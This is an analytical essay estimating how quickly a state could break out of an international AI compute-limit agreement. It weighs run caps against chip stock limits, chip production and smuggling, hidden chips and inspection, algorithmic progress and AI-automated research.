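How many of these chips one run could use depends on how they share the work. In the usual method of training, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data. After every step, the groups combine their results so that the copies stay identical. Fast links make this quick within a building, but chips at distant sites wait longer for each other's results. The sites can exchange results less often, but the model may then learn less from each FLOP. Pooling also mixes chips that need different software. Anthropic, for example, uses Nvidia, Amazon and Google chips, while OpenAI uses mainly Nvidia's.

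GPT-4.5 shows that a developer can train a frontier model on several clusters at once, though that run required new software and had a difficult start. The loss of efficiency from splitting a run across sites still seems to have mattered in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that companies lacked enough compute in one location to do a larger run efficiently. A developer could probably combine a few large, well-connected sites for one run, but adding hundreds of small ones would help little.

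Scattered chips are much more useful for work other than the main training run. Separate experiments don't need to exchange anything while they run, and neither do copies of a model writing synthetic data. If this work takes up most of the chip time, a government can do it at small sites and reserve its largest data centre for the main run.

### Routes that avoid a large new run

A party with many chips may not need to train from scratch. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can continue training from that point. Under the MIRI proposal, people may keep using models from before the agreement, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. A government could take the best of these from its firms. A state without such firms could download an open model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that anything the best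 models can do is likely to be widely available in less than a year.

OpenAI's recent models show how much post-training can improve existing weights. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. Each full generation of GPT had previously used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. But GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

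Epoch AI puts GPT-4o's own training at between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If post-training takes 1% to 30% of that, it needs 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At the utilisation of a main run, A's million chips would finish even the larger amount in about ten hours, and B's ten thousand would finish it in 43 days. The lower utilisation of reinforcement learning might double these times. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so matching today's best models this way would take longer.

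MIRI's separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would rule out nearly all of that range. If an agreement capped only the main run, A could do this post-training legally and obtain a much better model without breaking out. The same would be true if the agreement capped each round of post-training but not their total.

A can also spend more computation when it uses a model. Many models do better if they reason for longer before answering, or if they make several attempts and choose the best. A cap on training runs doesn't restrict this. A has a hundred times as many chips as B, so it can do a hundred times as much. The gain is hard to express as an equivalent amount of training. MIRI acknowledges that researchers understand the effects of post-training and of computation during use much less well than the effects of the main training run.

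A stock limit restricts all of these routes, since each needs chips, but it does not rule them out. B would need four years to train a new model of Grok 4's size. If it has good weights and can reach its target through post-training, it may need only a month or two. An agreement that relies on a stock limit would then have to control the weights as well.

Nobody knows how much further post-training could take today's models. OpenAI eventually went back to working on pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from its basic data. Chen told Core Memory in late 2025 that the company had spent the previous half year strengthening it.

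### Would a long pause cost teams their skill?

If an agreement kept teams from doing large training runs for years, they might lose the skill, and the two-week estimate for A would be far too short. OpenAI's experience is the closest thing to a test of this. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI had problems with pre-training while its flagship models all shared one base, and later fixed them. Chen describes the half-year effort as "building that muscle" and says it included assembling a new team.

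This is weak evidence of lost practice. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 during the same period, so its engineers had not been away from large runs for long. Chen was also answering questions about a rival's new model, which gave him a reason to stress how much OpenAI had improved. The half year may be how long it takes to catch up with a competitor.

There is better reason to think that some of the skill comes only from large runs. The GPT-4.5 engineers, whom Lockwood quotes, had to trace a fault that crashed the system once in every hundred or thousand steps. They also had to judge whether odd-looking results during the run were dangerous, and alarming results turned out to be harmless about half the time. An engineer who had spent five years on runs below 10^24 FLOP would have had little practice at either task.

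On the other hand, A's engineers would still operate a million chips every day and have their old code and records. AI systems could also do some of the work. Iran kept its knowledge of centrifuges when it gave up uranium. No country has yet stopped training large models and then started again, so the size of the effect is a guess.

If relearning took half a year, the delay would matter much more under a run cap than under a low stock limit. It would lengthen A's breakout time from two weeks to more than six months, and B's from four years to four and a half. But the other parties could not safely rely on this delay, because inspectors can count chips but have no comparable way to measure a team's skill.

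## How quickly could a party under a stock limit obtain more chips?

Country B's run takes four years if it trains only on the ten thousand chips it held when it left the agreement. A government that has just broken an agreement would presumably try to get more, so the calculation needs a term for new supply.

Say B starts with N₀ chips and adds p chips a month. The original chips work for the whole run of T months, so they contribute N₀T chip-months. By the end B has also added pT new chips. Because these arrive at a steady rate, the average new chip has worked for only half the run, and together they contribute pT²/2. The run finishes when the two contributions add up to the work the model requires:

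N₀T + pT²/2 = C / (s × u)

With s in FLOP per month, the right-hand side is about 475,000 chip-months for a model of Grok 4's size. B's initial 10,000 chips alone would take 47.5 months to train it. If B adds 10,000 chips a month from the day it leaves the agreement, training takes 8.8 months, and B has about 98,000 chips by the end.

In that case the new chips do more than four-fifths of the computation, so the size of the permitted stock hardly matters. Even if the agreement had left B with no chips, the run would take just under ten months. Larger models also become feasible, because the growing stock speeds up the later part of the run. Training a model with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the estimate for the largest model of 2026, would take B ten years without new chips and 15 months with them.

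A low stock limit therefore keeps breakout time long only if new chips are slow to arrive. If the first new chips arrive after D months, the second term becomes p(T − D)²/2. With D = 24, B needs about 30 months. Its old chips do half of the computation in the first 24 months, and the growing stock does the rest in the next six. Whether a 24-month delay is realistic depends mostly on what the agreement did to the chip factories.

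### Restarting production

A stock limit can leave chip factories open, since many of them also make processors and memory for phones and computers. B would then only have to switch production lines to AI chips and wait for the first batch. In its model of the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, Epoch AI allows five months from starting a wafer (the silicon disc that holds many chips) to finishing the chip. ECIA, an American trade association for electronic components, gives a range of 12 weeks to more than six months, depending on the chip's complexity. AI chips are among the most complex, so five months seems reasonable. With D = 5, B's run takes 13 months.

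Switching production lines from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can be quick. AI chips usually need HBM, which manufacturers build by stacking ordinary memory chips. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, which would still be less than a tenth of CXMT's memory production. This suggests that a country with a large ordinary memory industry can raise its HBM output several times over within a year.

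If the agreement closed the factories but left them standing, the delay is much harder to estimate. Almost the only evidence comes from *Renesas Electronics*, an encyclopedia article on the Japanese chipmaker. A fire stopped production at the company's Naka plant in March 2021, and the plant was running again the next month. The company has also reopened a closed plant at Kofu to make power semiconductors. Neither plant makes anything as advanced as an AI processor. Naka also still had its staff, suppliers and customers, whereas a plant left idle for years under a treaty would have lost most of them. The delay could range from a few months to the time needed to build a new plant.

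There is far more evidence on new plants. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) covers about 635 plants built between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to production was 682 days, or 22 months, and in China it was 701 days. Exyte, a firm that builds such plants, reports an average of 19 months in Taiwan, from permits and design to handover of the plant, in *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*. Semiconductor Digest gives 38 months for the United States and 34 for Europe, up to the point where the plant can start its first wafers.

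The 24 months in the example is therefore close to the average for a new plant, but it leaves out the five months or so that the first wafers need to become chips and the time the plant takes to reach full output. C.C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, said in 2026 that a plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, according to SemiWiki. If B's first chips arrive after 29 months and its output then climbs steadily to 10,000 a month over a year and a half, the whole run takes 39 months.

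| When new chips arrive | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10,000 a month, immediately | 8.8 months |
| 10,000 a month, after 5 months (factories still working) | 13 months |
| 10,000 a month, after 24 months | 30 months |
| After 29 months, climbing to 10,000 a month over 18 months (new plant) | 39 months |
| Never | 47.5 months |

A new plant would thus save B only about eight months on a model of Grok 4's size, because the old chips would have done most of the training before the plant reached useful output. For the larger model of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the same plant would cut the time from ten years to four.

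Even 39 months may be too short for a country that has to learn as it builds. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*, TSMC's first plant in Arizona took about five years from groundbreaking to production because of labour problems, rising costs and cultural differences. TSMC expected its next plants there to take closer to the two years it needs in Taiwan. All these times also assume that somebody will sell B the equipment. Exyte estimates that equipment makes up more than 80% of a plant's cost, and only a few foreign firms make the most advanced equipment. If the parties had destroyed that equipment as well, the better estimate would be the decade or more that Scher and colleagues suggest for rebuilding the whole industry.

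### Somewhere to put the chips

New chips also need buildings with power and cooling. Huawei's Horinger site has 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, the 98,000 that B holds at the end of its 8.8-month run would need about 200 megawatts.

xAI reached 200 megawatts at Colossus 2 in six months, while comparable sites built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. The four-month record behind the notice period that Finke recommends is shorter still, but Finke gives 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site. Larger sites have usually taken longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range from 1 to 3.6 years between the start of construction and one gigawatt, which is about five times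 what B needs.

Waiting for a building delays B less than waiting for chips, because chips keep arriving while B builds. If B's factories deliver from the first day but its new hall takes six months, B can install 60,000 chips at once when the hall opens, and it finishes the run after 10.5 months instead of 8.8. If the hall takes 15 months, B finishes after 17. If B also has to rebuild a factory, it can finish the hall long before the factory produces its first chips.

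B may not need to build new data centres, because a country that gave up a large stock of chips to meet the limit would still have the buildings that housed them, unless the agreement required it to demolish them or disconnect the power. Installing new machines would still take time. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between the completion of a data centre's roof and its first operation, which covers fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. An old AI data centre would already have much of this in place. Installation is also unlikely to be the bottleneck at 10,000 chips a month. Epoch AI records that Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025, or about 18,000 a month.

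A cautious estimate of breakout time for a country with empty data centre halls should therefore add little or no time for building data centres, and focus on how soon the country can get chips.

### Own factories or imports

China is the clearest example of a country that can make AI chips without the other parties' consent, although so far it has relied heavily on foreign parts. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will sell 5.9 million much faster chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei accounts for about four-fifths of Chinese AI chip production by computing power, so China's total is probably equivalent to around 1.1 million H100s, or 92,000 a month.

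Much of this output depends on foreign memory. In late 2024, before American export controls took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Of this year's 1.5 million chips, only 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can supply, and the rest will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

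The newest Ascend chips are about half as fast as an H100, so the 240,000 with Chinese HBM amount to about 120,000 H100-equivalents a year, or 10,000 a month, which is also the rate in the worked example. The table shows, for each of these supplies, how long B's run would take if B started with 10,000 chips and could draw on the supply from the first day.

| Source of new chips, at 2026 rates | H100-equivalents a month | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
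|---|---|---|
| Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | 10,000 | 8.8 months |
| Huawei, with all Chinese memory | 42,000 | 4.5 months |
| Huawei, with all memory sources | 73,000 | 3.5 months |
| Nvidia | 1.9 million | 3 weeks |

The times for Huawei are probably too short. Huawei designed its slower-memory chips to read users' prompts, which demands little of memory, so they would be less useful for training. Its software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia. If utilisation were half the assumed 40%, the time in the first row would rise from 8.8 months to about 13. It would not double because B could add more chips during the longer run.

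However, Chinese memory production is growing fast. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make nearly a million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, about eight times the 2026 figure. The forecast assumes no limits on production, but if China later left an agreement, memory plants it had built for other purposes would still count towards p.

A count of finished chips would have missed the stockpile of 13 million memory stacks, which Epoch AI calculates was enough for one to two million Ascend chips. If an agreement limits only finished chips, a party could hold the parts for many more and exceed the limit in the time it takes to assemble them.

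How quickly a country without its own chip factories could obtain more chips depends on whether the sellers comply. If they all do, p is close to zero and B's run takes four years. If one does not, the run can take far less time. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would get more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so a run of Grok 4's size would take five days on three million of them.

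Smuggling lies between these cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents over the three years from 2023, or about 18,000 a month. At that rate, nearly twice the one in the worked example, B could finish its run in less than seven months. But those chips were diverted from a legal trade of millions of chips. If every country had accepted a low stock limit, there would be far fewer chips to smuggle, and a missing shipment would be a larger share of the total.

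The United States also relies partly on imports. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of the processors in Taiwan, and two of the three main HBM suppliers are South Korean. An American breakout without Taiwan's help would have to rely on TSMC's plants in Arizona and on Intel. China would have worse chips but more of the supply chain at home. A single limit on chip numbers could therefore leave the two countries with quite different breakout times, and negotiators would have to estimate p and D separately for each.

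### Chips that inspectors do not know about

A party with H hidden chips can finish the run within C / (H × s × u), however few chips it may legally hold. Once the limit is low enough that the run would take nearly that long, tightening it further would add little time.

The most detailed estimates of H come from the AI Futures Project's work on Plan A. Most AI chips are in very large data centres, and under the plan the American and Chinese governments would trace the rest through the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and other companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the project's estimate that the governments could find about 98.5% of existing chips this way, which could leave about 1.5% hidden.

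The project also estimated how much AI compute a competent Chinese effort could divert before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation, assuming the effort began a year before the deal and the United States carried out its side well. The median estimate is roughly 0.5% of the world's AI compute, with an 80% interval from 0.1% to 1.4%. The project thinks an American effort could probably hide a similar share, though it studied that case less closely.

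These percentages sound small, but the world now has about 50 million H100-equivalents.

| Hidden share of 50 million | H100-equivalents | Longest possible time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 9.5 months |
| 0.5% | 250,000 | 58 days |
| 1.5% | 750,000 | 19 days |

A party with 40,000 declared chips, the most the limit allows, would need a year to complete a training run of Grok 4's size. Another 250,000 hidden chips would cut that to 50 days. If the limit were zero, the hidden chips alone would take only eight days longer.

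The 98.5% figure may be too optimistic. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracker covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites, up from about 15% ten months earlier. Epoch AI found these sites using satellite images, permits and other open sources. Governments with inspectors and access to company records should do much better, but to reach 98.5% they would have to find nearly all of the remaining compute, which includes many smaller sites.

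Smuggling gives more reason for doubt. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China make up between 1.5% and 8% of all the computing power sold by the end of 2025. Even the low end is about as large as the share that the AI Futures Project expects governments to lose track of. The comparison is imperfect because smuggled chips are missing only from American records. China may know where they are, and would have to declare them under an agreement, but the other parties would have no sales records to check that declaration against. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs better ways to monitor China's total because the uncertainty about it is so large. For China, then, 1.5% of the world's chips is better treated as a plausible hidden stock than as a safe upper limit.

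The AI Futures Project is nevertheless fairly relaxed about hidden chips in Plan A, because it is concerned with whether they could produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. That requires years of research as well as a training run. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that a covert project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage from it. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. Roughly half of the 200 million goes to AI research, so the covert project has about a two-hundredth of everyone else's research compute. It could still train a model of Grok 4's size in a month, but by 2029 such a model would be far behind those in lawful use.

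One objection to low stock limits is that they make hidden chips more important. In Plan A the lawful stock keeps growing, so a fixed number of hidden chips matters less every year. A member of the AI Futures Project has raised the example of 100,000 hidden chips. Against a lawful stock of 200 million, they are one chip in two thousand and give little advantage. But if the parties had dismantled the chip industry and kept ten thousand chips each, the hidden 100,000 would give their holder ten times as much computing power as any rival. The rivals would also have no quick way to catch up, since they would face the same delays in restarting production.

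The objection concerns the advantage a cheat would gain over other countries, but it doesn't show that the cheat would finish sooner. A hundred thousand chips would take 145 days to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP however many chips other countries lawfully hold. A large lawful stock elsewhere offers some protection if the fear is that one country will dominate the others, but none if the agreement exists because a certain model would be dangerous in anyone's hands.

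Defenders of low limits can reply that small lawful stocks make large projects easier to notice. To rule out a hidden project of 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors must account for 99.8% of the chips in a world with 50 million, and for 99.95% in a world with 200 million. In a world with one million, 90% would be enough. A large new data centre would also stand out if hardly any lawful ones were left. At Horinger's ratio, 250,000 H100-equivalents would need over 500 megawatts. Newer chips would need less, but Epoch AI notes that the cooling equipment of such sites is hard to hide from satellites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds short-notice inspections and protection for whistleblowers, and argues that registering a very large share of chips at the outset would leave few for a cheat to use.

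The reply is stronger for chips made after the agreement begins, when production is low and inspectors can follow each one from the factory, than for chips that already exist. To get from 50 million chips down to one million, the parties would have to verify what happened to the other 49 million. A 1.5% error in the original count is 750,000 chips, however low the final limit is. Heat and power use appear only once the chips are running, so the parties could use them to detect a breakout in progress, but not to check beforehand whether the original count was complete.

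## How does algorithmic progress shorten each window?

The training compute that a given capability requires falls over time. Developers keep finding better designs, training methods and data, so each year they can match last year's models with fewer FLOP. This is algorithmic progress. If the requirement falls by a factor g every year, a model that takes C FLOP when an agreement begins takes C/g^t after t years. A party that leaves the agreement at that point needs a run of

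T = C / (g^t × N × s × u)

Algorithmic progress shrinks the required training run by the same proportion under a run cap and a stock limit. The usual historical estimate of g is about 3, and at that rate the requirement falls to a ninth in two years. Country A's million chips could then match Grok 4 in 1.6 days instead of 14.5, and Country B's ten thousand could do it in 161 days instead of four years.

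| Years between the start and the exit | A, g = 3 | B, g = 3 | A, g = 10 | B, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.5 days | 4 years | 14.5 days | 4 years |
| 1 | 4.8 days | 16 months | 1.4 days | 145 days |
| 2 | 1.6 days | 161 days | 3.5 hours | 14 days |
| 3 | 13 hours | 54 days | 21 minutes | 1.4 days |

A's run remains a hundredth as long as B's, but B's agreement loses far more days in which the other parties can respond. Over the first two years at g = 3, A's run shortens by 13 days and B's by nearly 1,300.

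The days cut from A's training run barely change its breakout time, because once the run takes less than two days, the steps around it take nearly all the time. If freeing the chips, linking them, post-training and testing take two months under either limit, A's breakout time falls from 74 days to 62 over the two years, while B's falls from about four years to seven months. The trial runs may also get shorter, but engineers would still need as much time to learn from them.

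The advantage of the low stock limit therefore shrinks over time. B's run takes 1,432 days longer than A's at the start, but 159 days longer after two years at g = 3, and 14 days longer at g = 10. For a run that matches Grok 4 to still take one year, the parties would have to lower the limit from 40,000 chips to 4,400 after two years at g = 3, or to 400 at g = 10.

### Starting now or waiting for better methods

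A party with few chips can start its training run on the day it leaves the agreement, or it can wait for better methods and run for a shorter time. This choice hardly arises for A.

Suppose a run would take W years with the methods available at exit, and a developer cannot change its methods once the run starts. If B waits S years, the run takes W/g^S years, and B finishes after S + W/g^S years. While B waits, the length of the run shrinks at a rate of ln(g) times its current length, where ln is the natural logarithm. Waiting longer therefore lets B finish sooner as long as the run would still take more than 1/ln(g) years. B should start once the run is down to that length.

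At g = 3 the best run lasts 0.91 years, or 11 months. B should wait 16 months and then train for 11, finishing after 2.25 years instead of four. At g = 10 the best run lasts about five months, and B finishes after 1.4 years. A's run takes 14.5 days, far less than the best run length in either case, so A should start at once.

Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* derived the same rule for a developer waiting for better hardware, and found that hardware progress alone would justify runs of up to 3.55 years. Epoch AI calculates a nine-month limit for commercial runs by applying this rule to improvements in both methods and hardware. B cannot buy newer chips, so only better methods count, and its limit is 11 months.

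B would finish even sooner if it could adopt each improvement during the run. It would then start at once and finish after ln(1 + W × ln g)/ln g years, which is 1.5 years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10. Real runs probably fall between this case and one in which nothing can be improved after the start, because a developer can change the training data or the post-training late in a run but can rarely change the basic design of the model.

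All these times assume that algorithmic progress continues after B leaves. If other countries stopped sharing their research, B would have to make the progress itself, with fewer than a hundredth of the chips that OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. B could use its chips for experiments during the 16 months of waiting, but having so few would make it hard to match the pace of a worldwide industry. If progress stopped when B left, the run would take the full four years.

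### A cap that erodes without a breach

Algorithmic progress also lets a party train more capable models while complying. After t years, a run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model that would have taken 10^24 × g^t FLOP with the original methods, a figure called its effective compute. Grok 4 used 500 times MIRI's ceiling, so a run at the ceiling matches its effective compute after ln(500)/ln(g) years, which is 5.7 years at g = 3 and 2.7 years at g = 10. A could then train an equivalent model in 42 minutes without breaking the agreement.

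A stock limit without a run cap loses its effect even sooner. B's agreement doesn't limit the size of training runs, so B can wait 16 months, train for 11 and have its model after 2.25 years without breaking any rule. If the agreement also included the cap, B would have to wait the 5.7 years like anyone else under the cap.

Algorithmic progress starts to weaken the ceiling before an agreement takes effect. MIRI imagined that its draft would need one to two years to come into force. After two years at g = 3, a training run at the ceiling would be equivalent to a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the methods available when the draft appeared. At g = 10, it would be equivalent to 10^26 FLOP. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at the ceiling will be more capable by then, potentially much more, and MIRI gives this as one reason for setting the ceiling well below the frontier.

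MIRI's draft lets the parties change the thresholds, so they could keep lowering the ceiling to compensate for algorithmic progress, but they would not have much room. The ceiling would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, after about four years at g = 3 and after two at g = 10. MIRI chose that level because hobbyists and ordinary users would not reach it by accident.

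### How fast is algorithmic progress?

The figure of 3 a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how performance depended on model size, amount of data and date. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a similar range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study.

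Ho and colleagues studied only pre-training, and their data end before developers began training models to reason at length. Most later estimates include some post-training, and several are higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from the growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, subtracts the part that more training compute explains, and attributes the rest to better methods. The result is a 3.5-fold gain a year, with an interval from about 2 to 37. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for pairs of models in which the later one matches the earlier with less compute. The median saving is about tenfold a year, but savings for individual pairs range from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

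Scher went further in the December 2025 essay *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For a series of benchmark scores, Scher identified the models that reached each score with less compute than any earlier model, then measured how fast the minimum compute fell. The median across scores was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted mean was nearly 60-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

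A commenter objected that a sound method would not produce yearly rates ranging from 2 at one score to 30,000 at another, and that newer models may score higher partly because their training targeted the benchmarks. When Scher reran the analysis without two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute, the mean rate fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter's own forecast was similar to that median: the compute needed for one particular score would fall about 13-fold over the following year, from 3.8 × 10^24 to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The two therefore disagreed more about how much the data could prove than about the likely rate.

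Scher distinguishes matching an existing capability from advancing the frontier. Matching is easier, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But this technique cannot make the small model more capable than the larger one.

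The right value of g for breakout therefore depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If it is meant to keep a party from matching a model that others already have, the catch-up rate applies, and a g of 10 or 20 may be realistic. If it is meant to prevent superintelligence, the frontier rate applies, because no existing model can serve as a teacher. Existing models stay in use under the MIRI draft, so a party that wants only a version of one of them that needs less compute would have a teacher available.

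Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses a factor of 10 a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and thinks much of the gain comes from better data. Ho also concedes a weakness in that study, which assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Dropping that assumption could make the measured rate substantially higher or lower.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

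An agreement that limits compute could also make these estimates too high. Some improvements save a larger share of compute as training runs grow, so part of the measured progress may stop if runs stop growing.

The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The rate that Ho and colleagues found implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with modern components and then replaced those components with older ones. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten.

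Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM, at several sizes. The Transformer was about six times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues to about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023, the advantage reaches several hundredfold. In total, the progress they could reconstruct multiplied efficiency by 3,360, or by a factor of about 2.1 a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that progress came from the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer and a new rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

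The result depends on a long extrapolation. Ho points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and at less than 10^17 for the LSTM. But other evidence also suggests that progress is slow when scale is fixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time on eight H100s, and publish every record. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found that the compute needed for such a model had fallen by a factor of only about 1.6 a year since 2019, or 2.2 with better data included.

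| Estimate | What it measures | g | A's run after two years | B's run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small models, fixed data | 1.6 | 5.7 days | 565 days |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training at the scale of notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 3.3 days | 328 days |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.6 days | 161 days |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks that agents complete | 3.5 | 1.2 days | 118 days |
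| Ho's guess in 2026 | All training | 10 | 3.5 hours | 14 days |
| Scher's guess | Catching up, all training | 20 | 52 minutes | 4 days |

Across this range, B's window after two years varies from a year and a half to less than a week, while A's is short in every row.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from using a few good methods in ever larger runs. Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and a run cap would stop that growth for everyone who complies. If algorithmic progress slowed to 1.6-fold a year, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would take 13 years to match Grok 4 instead of 5.7.

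Limits could also slow the discovery of new methods. A method that pays off only in large runs may look useless in a small test, and Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute, including regulatory ones, to hide such methods from researchers. Under MIRI's ceiling, A cannot test a method above 10^24 FLOP, but its million chips could perform about 12,600 tests of that size in a year. B's chips could perform 126 such tests a year. If B's agreement has no run cap, B can also test at 10^25 FLOP, but each test of that size takes a month.

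When A breaks out, it returns to large scale all at once, without knowing how the methods it developed under the cap will work there. Some may save more compute than they did in small runs, while others may fail. According to Ho, Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A defector's first big run after five years of improvements untested at large scale is therefore riskier than dividing by g^t suggests.

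An agreement that limits compute cannot be counted on to lower g to 1.6. Ho observes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Collecting and filtering data takes few large runs, so neither chip limits nor caps on training runs would slow that work much. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also don't cover reasoning training, which by one estimate improved results on some benchmarks as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

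### Can AI systems speed up research without more chips?

AI systems now do part of the work that produces algorithmic progress, so g could rise even if the number of chips stays the same. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report Anthropic figures on how much of the company's research and development AI completes while people supervise it only in broad terms. The share was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives a smaller sign of the same change. Contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year before.

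Once AI does all the research, better efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find further improvements. But ideas also get harder to find. The net effect depends on the returns to research, r, defined so that doubling the total research done so far raises efficiency by a factor of 2^r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because the growing workforce outweighs the increasing difficulty, and slows if r is below 1.

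Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else ran short, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) instead mainly measures the compute needed to run models rather than to train them. It puts yearly growth on a logarithmic scale at 0.92 for efficiency, a factor of 2.5, and at 0.86 for research staff. The ratio of the two makes r about 1.07, barely above the threshold.

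If algorithmic progress sped up tenfold, the gain that takes a year at g = 3 would arrive every five weeks. B would then finish soonest by waiting 18 weeks and training for five, so it would have its model after about five months instead of 2.25 years. A's run takes 14.5 days, so A would still start at once.

The dispute is mostly about whether chips for experiments would run short first. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate what it would take for AI progress to accelerate without any growth in compute or human staff. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so this feedback loop does not yet sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger.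 They also warn that it would weaken if AI researchers had to wait for chips to test their ideas.

Nobody has settled how badly researchers need those chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far labour can replace experiments was inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude that a shortage of chips alone could prevent the explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but that it is unclear whether they do. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from much smaller tests, and AI might improve those predictions. Epoch AI's Ho expects the shortage of compute to slow progress substantially, but still sees about a 15% chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year.

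Time may also run short, because a developer learns the full effect of a new method only at the end of a long training run. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI researchers could avoid the wait by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, but say it is unclear how much progress that would allow. Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results might hold back even millions of AI researchers.

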